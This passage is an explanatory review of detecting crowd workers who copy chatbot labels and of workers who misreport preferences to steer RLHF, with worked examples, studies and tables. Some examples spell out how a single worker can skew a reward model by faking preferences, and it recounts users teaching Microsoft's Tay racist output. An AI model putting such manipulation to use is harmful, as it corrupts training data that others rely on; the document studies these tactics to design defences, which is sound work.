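In the toxic-comments example, 75% of the comments that the model calls toxic are contested. Two honest workers both find one of these comments toxic with probability 0.19, compared with 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if their opinions were unrelated. The probability that both find it not toxic is also 0.03 higher than if their opinions were unrelated, so they earn 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06. They also earn 0.06 on the comments that the model calls not toxic. A copier gives the same label to every comment within each group, so she matches her peer equally often on shared and different comments, and earns zero.

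Honest workers' scores also fall, from 0.075 to 0.06, so the requester must pay them $1.67 per point instead of $1.33 to cover 10 cents' worth of reading effort.

### What the method assumes

The calculation is simple because the model always gives the same answer. In practice, chatbots vary their answers, and workers may use a different model from the requester's. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask how much the requester can still learn from a copier's label after seeing its own model's label.

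To protect against every possible strategy, they need two strong assumptions. A copier's label must give the requester almost no further information about the true answer, and two copiers' labels must give almost no further information about each other. (As with Liu and Chen's method, whether a comment is contested can stand in for the true answer.) If both assumptions hold, no strategy can beat honesty by more than a margin of error, but that margin can be large. With two labels and an error of 0.01 in each assumption, their formula allows a gain of 0.28, more than four times what an honest worker earns in the example.

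These assumptions are necessary because workers can combine their own opinions with the model's answers. For example, a worker might form an opinion, look up the model's answer, and say "not toxic" only if both are "not toxic". Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which two workers gain by doing this, but the case relies on a direct link between a worker's opinion and the model's answer, which their theory otherwise rules out.

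A much weaker assumption is enough for what the paper calls naive strategies, in which a worker answers some items honestly and guesses or copies on the rest. It requires that, within the piles, the labels of two honest workers be more closely related than those of two copiers or those of a copier and an honest worker.

Even this can fail if the model is slightly unpredictable. Suppose the model in the toxic-comments example departs from its usual answer one time in ten, independently each time someone asks. The requester's label then no longer reveals exactly what copiers will say. Two honest workers paired together now earn 0.066 each, a copier paired with an honest worker earns 0.026, and two copiers paired together earn 0.103 each. Copying therefore pays better than honesty once more than about a third of workers copy.

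### Tests with simulated copiers

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two existing datasets. In the first, Mechanical Turk workers had labelled 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. The second had 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each rated on a five-point scale by two ordinary Prolific workers and two experts.

Nobody knows which of these workers cheated, so the researchers treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. Up to a fifth of the workers became copiers, who submitted an AI model's labels for everything. Up to another fifth guessed at random, and up to a fifth gave the most common label 90% of the time.

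They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen original worker scores higher than a randomly chosen simulated cheater. An AUC of 1 means that the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows the average AUC when copiers used GPT-4, with the 10th percentile across runs in brackets. Error-rate estimation is an older method that alternates between guessing the true labels from the workers' votes and estimating each worker's accuracy against those guesses.

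| Labels | Error-rate estimation | Correlated agreement | Conditioned correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.81 (0.70) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Chatbot comparisons | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

The new method was only slightly better than ordinary correlated agreement on comments, but much better on chatbot comparisons. There, the older methods sometimes did worse than chance, ranking copiers above the original workers.

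Error-rate estimation outperformed the new method on the chatbot comparisons when workers copied from GPT-3.5 or the small model Phi, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.97 against 0.91 and 0.93. Older methods also work well when few workers copy, because the copied labels then stand out from the rest.

Some real workers scored below the average cheater. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these workers may already have been cheating or may have had unusually difficult items. They may also have held sincere minority opinions, which correlated agreement penalises with or without the piles.

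The researchers also checked the assumptions by asking each model for its labels three times, once for the requester and once for each of two copiers. The next table shows how closely the labels were still related within the piles when all three sets came from GPT-4. The measure is twice the average score the workers would earn.

| Labels | Two people | Two GPT-4 copiers |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.165 | 0.029 |
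| Offensive | 0.151 | 0.092 |
| Toxic | 0.199 | 0.104 |
| Chatbot comparisons | 0.225 | 0.256 |

The strong assumptions generally failed, since they require the values in the right-hand column to be close to zero. The weaker one held for the comments but not for the chatbot comparisons, where the answers of two GPT-4 copiers remained more closely related than those of two people. The method still caught copiers in the chatbot comparisons, probably because at most a fifth of the simulated workers copied, so a copier's peers were mostly honest. It might not catch them if copying were common.

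### Finding the right model

The method works best when the requester uses the same model as the copiers. When the models differed, the copiers' labels often stayed much more closely related to people's labels than random guesses would be. The simulations also favored the method by using the same prompt for the requester and the copiers, whereas real copiers write their own prompts and may ask only "is this rude?"

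If a requester suspects that workers are copying from any of several models, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating each worker's score with each model and keeping the lowest. A copier should score badly with at least one model, while an honest worker should score reasonably well with all of them. This worked in simulations where copiers chose between two models, but the requester knew which two. In most of the tests, model labels for only half of the items were enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement.

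Zhang and colleagues worry less about copiers who each use a different model, because those copiers' labels would be less alike and older methods could flag them as outliers. That was reasonable for the models they tested, some of which were small and often disagreed with people. It is less convincing for recent models, because Nakamura and colleagues' results suggest that a copier using one would look like an ordinary careful worker.

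Some chatbot raters also write critiques, which contain more information than a label. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of their method on peer reviews of 500 research papers. They turned each review into 19 scores for its attitude to matters such as novelty and clarity, removed the part of those scores that pointed in the same direction as the scores of an AI-written review, and compared what was left. This distinguished copiers from people who wrote their own reviews better than comparing the reviews directly did, but this version of the method has no theoretical guarantee.

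### Models that disagree the way people do

The five models in the main tests, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old. Nakamura and colleagues tested models released up to April 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their agreement with one another averaged 0.61, where 0 is chance. All but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with the students. On the seven harder tasks, the students' agreement with one another fell to 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

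The models also disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided the students. On a measure that runs from 0 when all 13 models agree to 0.5 when they split evenly, disagreement averaged about 0.08 on texts where the students were unanimous and about 0.24 where they weren't. The tasks had written rules, so the models might do worse at matching personal reactions to insults. The method depends on how closely people's labels remain related within the piles, which Nakamura and colleagues didn't measure.

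Better models could weaken the method, because the requester's own model might reveal so much about a comment that honest workers have nothing left to add. Suppose the model in the toxic-comments example labeled every contested comment toxic and every mild one non-toxic. Among comments with the same model label, two honest workers' labels would be unrelated, and both workers would earn zero.

The other danger is that copiers' labels could vary just as people's do. Suppose a worker asks a chatbot what share of people would find a comment toxic, gets the correct answer (50% or 10%, depending on the comment), and labels it toxic with that probability. Her labels are then statistically identical to an honest worker's, so she earns the same 0.06. If the requester sorted comments by the same percentages to catch her, honest workers would earn nothing either.

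In 2025, models were still poor at imitating human disagreement. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how people would split on hate speech, emotions and chatbot preferences. They compared reasoning models, trained on problems with checkable answers, with ordinary chat models built on the same base. On the items that divided people most, the reasoning models came closer to the human split than the chat models did in only 18% of comparisons. Asking a model for a percentage nearly always worked better than asking it for a label many times, so a worker who simply pastes in a model's answers does not reproduce human disagreement well. In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly found that four open models, given examples to learn from, often missed the full range of people's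 opinions on hateful and offensive language.

More recent results from Nakamura and colleagues suggest the opposite, at least for copiers who use a variety of models. As a group, these copiers would agree on clear items and split on ambiguous ones, much as people do.

### Honest workers who agree with the model

An honest worker will often agree with the model, and a fair method shouldn't penalize her for it. Conditioned correlated agreement handles this better than a simpler rule that Zhang and colleagues also tested, which credits a worker only when she and a peer give the same label and it differs from the model's. Under that rule, a worker who shares the model's opinion of a comment can get no credit for reporting it. When copiers used GPT-3.5 on the toxicity labels, the simpler rule's average AUC was 0.47.

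With the piles, workers can still earn money by agreeing with the model. Suppose a worker in the toxic-comments example finds a comment toxic and the model also labels it toxic. Her own reaction makes it more likely that the comment is contested, so she thinks a peer has a 47.5% chance of calling it toxic, compared with 40% for a random comment in that pile. She gains 0.075 on average by saying "toxic". She differs from a copier because she disagrees with the model on other comments, in ways that other people share.

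A worker who sincerely agrees with the model on every comment earns nothing, and her labels can't show that she isn't copying. A requester who only wants information that the model lacks loses little by not paying her. But a requester who wants to know what people think loses a real opinion, and if workers like her leave, the remaining labels will make the public seem to disagree with the model more than it does. Because models can come close to the average opinion, the workers who risk going unpaid may include some with very ordinary views.

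A worker's sincere opinion can also change after she sees the model's answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 workers did subjective labelling tasks, some of them with an AI model's suggested labels. The suggestions didn't make workers faster, but they did make them more confident, and reviewing suggestions could change the distribution of labels. The models appeared to perform significantly better when evaluated against the assisted labels. A worker who reads a comment, checks a chatbot and comes to agree with the chatbot is neither simply honest nor simply copying, so the weaker assumption doesn't apply to her. If the requester's own software showed her the suggestion, it would be unfair to penalise her for accepting it.

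## Workers who want to influence the trained model

Peer-based payment schemes are designed for workers who care only about their pay and effort. A worker who wants a chatbot to be blunter, or a toxicity filter to allow her own side's jokes, also cares about how the requester uses her labels. She may read every item carefully and still misreport. A requester can respond by combining reports so that lying doesn't help the worker, or by paying enough to outweigh the temptation to lie.

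### Averages and medians

Three workers think a reply deserves 40, 50 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each wants the combined rating to be as close as possible to their own view. If the requester takes the average, honest ratings give 50. The third worker can raise the average to 60 by reporting 90. The first worker has the same reason to exaggerate downwards. If all three keep adjusting to one another, they end up reporting 0, 50 and 100. The average is back at 50, but the requester now thinks the workers disagree sharply.

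If the requester takes the median, the third worker gains nothing by reporting 90 instead of 60. Any report above 50 leaves the median at 50, and any report below 50 moves it further from 60. The second worker already has the result she wants. The median is therefore strategyproof, meaning no worker can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. This holds for any number of workers, as long as each prefers results closer to her own rating.

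A model's behaviour varies in many ways at once, which makes the median easier to exploit. Suppose a requester estimates how much weight each worker puts on warmth and on detail, takes the median weight for each quality, and has the model give the reply with the highest weighted total. Reply A scores 0.5 on both qualities, and reply B scores 0.75 on warmth and 0 on detail.

| Worker | Weight on warmth | Weight on detail | Value of A | Value of B |
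|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Second | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Median weights | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 3.75 |

The model gives reply A, but the first worker prefers B. If she claims to put no weight on detail, the median weight on detail falls from 4 to 2. A's total drops to 3.5, and B wins with 3.75 even though the other two workers prefer A. She does value detail, but she values warmth more, and she lies because she can only get a warmer reply by accepting a less detailed one.

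### Reward learning as a Borda count

Ordinary RLHF trains the reward model on all workers' pooled comparisons rather than taking medians. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another candidate. The reward model ranks replies by how often they win against the other replies, averaged over all workers. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any reply any score.

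Suppose two workers rank four replies A, B, C, D from best to worst, and a third ranks them B, A, C, D. Each worker compares every reply with the other three, so each reply is in nine comparisons. A wins eight of its comparisons and B wins seven, so the reward model scores A highest. If the third worker falsely claims that C and D are both better than A, A wins only six and B comes first, even though all her comparisons involving B are honest. A golden question could catch her if D is obviously bad, but not if all four replies are reasonable.

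Siththaranjan and colleagues infer the incentive to misreport from voting theory, where this weakness of the Borda count is well known. They don't measure whether workers act on it. They also show that the Borda count can neglect people with strong preferences. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, but poorer students badly need the information. A comparison records which reply a student prefers but not how strongly, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. A poorer student could counter this by exaggerating, which might improve the result in this case.

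*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* reaches a more favourable conclusion about pooled training, under different assumptions. It assumes that workers' preferences are weighted sums of a reply's features, that their labels contain no random error, and that the finished model faces the same mix of choices as in training. Under these assumptions, the model affects people, on average, as if it settled each choice by copying a randomly chosen worker. A worker who lies only makes the model less likely to choose what that worker wants, so the training is strategyproof.

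The two results differ partly because the Borda result concerns a model that always gives the highest-scoring reply, while the other allows some randomness in the model's choice. Engineers who train a chatbot to score as high as possible are closer to the first case. Random error in labels also matters, because a worker who slightly prefers one reply, and would honestly pick it 60% of the time, can pull the model further by picking it every time. Copying a random worker ignores how strongly people feel. The paper proves that the resulting loss in total welfare can be arbitrarily large, although it was limited in four real datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies.

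### The damage one worker can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers a requester who estimates each worker's preferences separately. Each worker compares pairs of replies and values a reply by a weighted sum of its features. She cares about what the final model does, and she can answer as if she had different weights. The requester wants the model that workers value most on average.

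Their simplest example uses replies with the same scores as A and B above. One worker cares only about warmth and another only about detail, each with a weight of 1. Reply A is worth 0.5 to both, while B is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second, so the model gives A if both answer honestly. If the first worker pretends to dislike detail, with a weight of −1, the two weights on detail cancel out and the model gives B. The first worker gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

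The damage can be much greater. In a simplified version of another of their examples, nine workers value reply A at 1 and reply B at 0, while a tenth values A at 0 and B at 0.01. B is also full of emoji, which nobody cares about. If the tenth worker pretends to value the emoji at 10, B's reported total rises to about 10, against 9 for A. The trained model switches to B, and the workers' actual total value falls from 9 to 0.01. She can fake such a strong preference by choosing replies with emoji almost every time. Under the usual statistical model, choosing one reply over another 73% of the time implies a difference in value of 1, and 99.995% of the time implies a difference of 10.

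This result applies to a research method that adds up separate estimates for each worker. When training pools all workers' comparisons, a worker who supplies one in ten thousand has far less influence on the model.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with no restrictions on preferences or replies, any strategyproof method (one under which no worker can gain by lying) can achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible result, where *k* is the number of workers. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule that can choose among three or more options must always follow one particular voter. Rules that use chance do little better. Suppose each of 100 workers has a different favourite reply, worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The shared choice is worth 99 in total, but following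 any one worker yields only about 1.

### A median with guarantees

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the model can vary every feature independently of the others. Training then pushes each feature as high or as low as possible, depending on whether its combined weight is positive or negative. A worker no longer has to give up detail to get warmth, so the lie in the three-worker table would be pointless. Their algorithm has four steps:

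1. Estimate each worker's weights from her own comparisons.
2. Work out the range of weights that is plausible given the limited data.
3. For each feature, find all the medians that are possible within those ranges.
4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of those medians.

Because the estimates contain errors, the method is only approximately strategyproof. The limit on what a worker can gain by lying is proportional to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* the number of comparisons per worker, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the limit. The comparisons must also cover everything the model might do, because a lie could otherwise push it towards behaviour for which there is little data.

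The shortfall from the best possible model is at most proportional to

√(*d*/*k*) + *k* × √(*d*/*n*),

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best model. Adding workers reduces the first term but increases the second. A requester who doubles the number of workers needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep the second term constant.

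The first term also depends on the median weight approaching the average weight as the number of workers grows. The proof assumes this happens for any distribution without extreme values, but the median and average stay apart when opinions are lopsided. Suppose 80% of students put a weight of −0.1 on information about grants and 20% put a weight of 1 on it. The average is 0.12, so the best model would provide the information. The median is −0.1 however many students take part, so the algorithm withholds the information.

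The assumption about features is also demanding. Adding detail to a reply usually makes it longer, and a model can't vary the two freely.

### Giving accurate workers more influence

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a scheme for a company that collects ratings repeatedly, for instance every week. Workers report the probability that one reply is better than another, and the company trains on a weighted average of their reports. It then releases the model, observes which replies customers actually prefer, and multiplies each worker's weight by

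1 − α × (average squared error of her reports),

where α sets how harsh the penalty is.

This is the quadratic score in another form, so a worker who wants to keep as much weight as possible does best by reporting what she believes. If she thinks a reply has a 70% chance of being preferred, she expects a squared error of 0.21 from saying so and 0.30 from claiming to be certain. With five workers and 100 rounds, the paper's formula sets α at about 0.12, and an honest worker would finish with about three times the weight of one who always claimed certainty. Hao and Duan prove that the scheme's average extra loss, compared with following the most accurate worker throughout, shrinks towards zero over time. They tested the scheme in simulations with randomly generated preferences.

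They also prove that the median isn't truthful in their setting. This doesn't contradict the example with ratings of 40, 50 and 60, because workers in that example wanted a result close to their own opinion. Here each worker wants her own report to be the one the company uses, so they all converge on some common number.

Kleine Buening and colleagues object that workers care about what the final model does, not only about their influence on the estimated preferences. A worker could be honest for months to build up weight, then use it to misreport on the few comparisons that matter to her. If she rates 50 pairs a week and claims to be certain about one on which she is undecided, her average squared error rises by only 0.005. That lowers her weight by about 0.06%, and in the last round there is no penalty at all.

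The scheme also needs customers' later choices to check workers' labels against. Those may be available for chatbot replies but not for toxicity labels. A worker whose tastes differ from most customers' would lose influence by answering honestly.

### Payments that outweigh the stake

A requester can also make lying expensive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points to research on VCG payments, which come from auctions and charge participants for the loss their reports impose on others. In the two-worker example, the liar would gain 0.25 and pay 0.5. But the requester would have to measure everyone's preferences in money, and few crowd workers would take a job that could charge them for their answers.

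Goel, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, in *Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives* (2020), use bonuses instead. In their example, customers report whether a web service was slow, and everyone's refund is *R* times the share who say it was. With *n* customers, one false complaint raises each refund by *R*/*n*, so without a bonus everyone complains. Goel and colleagues add a peer truth serum bonus and prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the payment per point exceeds

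*R* / (*n* × δ),

where δ is the number of points a customer expects to lose by lying.

In the toxic-comments example, a worker who finds a comment toxic expects to lose 0.8 points by labeling it "not toxic", so δ is 0.8. Suppose she wants a lenient filter, and moving the share of "not toxic" labels from zero to 100% would be worth $1,000 to her. If the requester collects 100,000 labels and each has the same influence, one lie is worth a cent to her, and paying 1.25 cents per point is enough to deter it. The requester must add this to the 50 cents per point that covers the effort of reading, or the worker would do better to label every comment "not toxic" without reading it.

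| Labels that share the influence | Value of one lie | Payment needed per point | Average cost of an honest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 cent | 51.25 cents | 61.5 cents |
| 10,000 | 10 cents | 62.5 cents | 75 cents |
| 500 | $2 | $3.00 | $3.60 |

In a large dataset, a bonus that already pays for careful reading therefore needs only a small increase. The last row is more worrying because a worker may care about just one topic. If only 500 labels concern a particular politician, they will largely determine how the filter treats comments about that politician. Workers who want a stricter filter are also harder to deter. Someone who finds a comment harmless loses only 0.27 points by calling it toxic, so the increase has to be three times as large.

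The calculation assumes that each label has a small, fixed effect. If five workers vote on whether to remove a contested comment and four of them are honest, the fifth worker's label decides the outcome 37.5% of the time. Goel and colleagues note that such thresholds lead to different results. The payment scheme also matters, because under correlated agreement with three labels, workers could call every rude comment "toxic" without losing pay. Even a tiny stake in the outcome would then be enough to make them do it.

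A bonus also doesn't stop workers from all lying in the same direction. If everyone denies that anything is toxic, they lose the bonus for honest work but get the filter they want without reading anything. Goel and colleagues prove that this stops being an equilibrium if some workers are always honest, even if nobody knows who they are. With 10% honest workers in the toxic-comments example, the payment per point would have to be about 30% higher. The proofs assume that everyone with a stake wants the same lie, so they don't cover a workforce split between people who want a stricter filter and others who want a more lenient one. Goel and colleagues tested the scheme only in simulations, using measurements of real web services.

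### Evidence that people steer AI training

No published study seems to have measured whether workers misreport their preferences to steer a model, and one contractor's account of sabotage is an anecdote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes workers as strategic once they understand how their reports are combined, but a contractor who rates replies for a large company may know little about that process.

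Users sometimes deliberately influence what an AI system learns. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours of its launch. These users were acting for fun and were not paid workers.

The closest experiments use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 Prolific participants responded to proposed splits of $10. About half read that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session. They rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group did. In a second experiment with over 300 people, participants training an AI that only other people would face also rejected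 more of these offers, at about the same rate as those who expected to face it themselves.

These participants gave up only a little money. They received 5% of the amount from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost them at most 15 cents. Those who trained the AI also saw a webcam icon in every round, which the control group didn't, so some may have behaved differently because they felt watched. Rejecting an offer also isn't a misreport, because nobody asked them to state an opinion.

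The change in behaviour may not be strategic either. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found the same pattern in five experiments, and it persisted when participants played again knowing they were no longer training an AI. Someone who rejected offers only to influence the AI would have stopped. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), the same researchers had participants train an AI that would respond to proposals. Participants tended to reject unfair offers even though accepting them would have earned more immediately and later, which suggests intuition more than calculation. Kool said in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". If paid workers behave similarly, what a worker gains from one lie in a large dataset may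 not predict well how often workers lie, because they won't be working out their influence.
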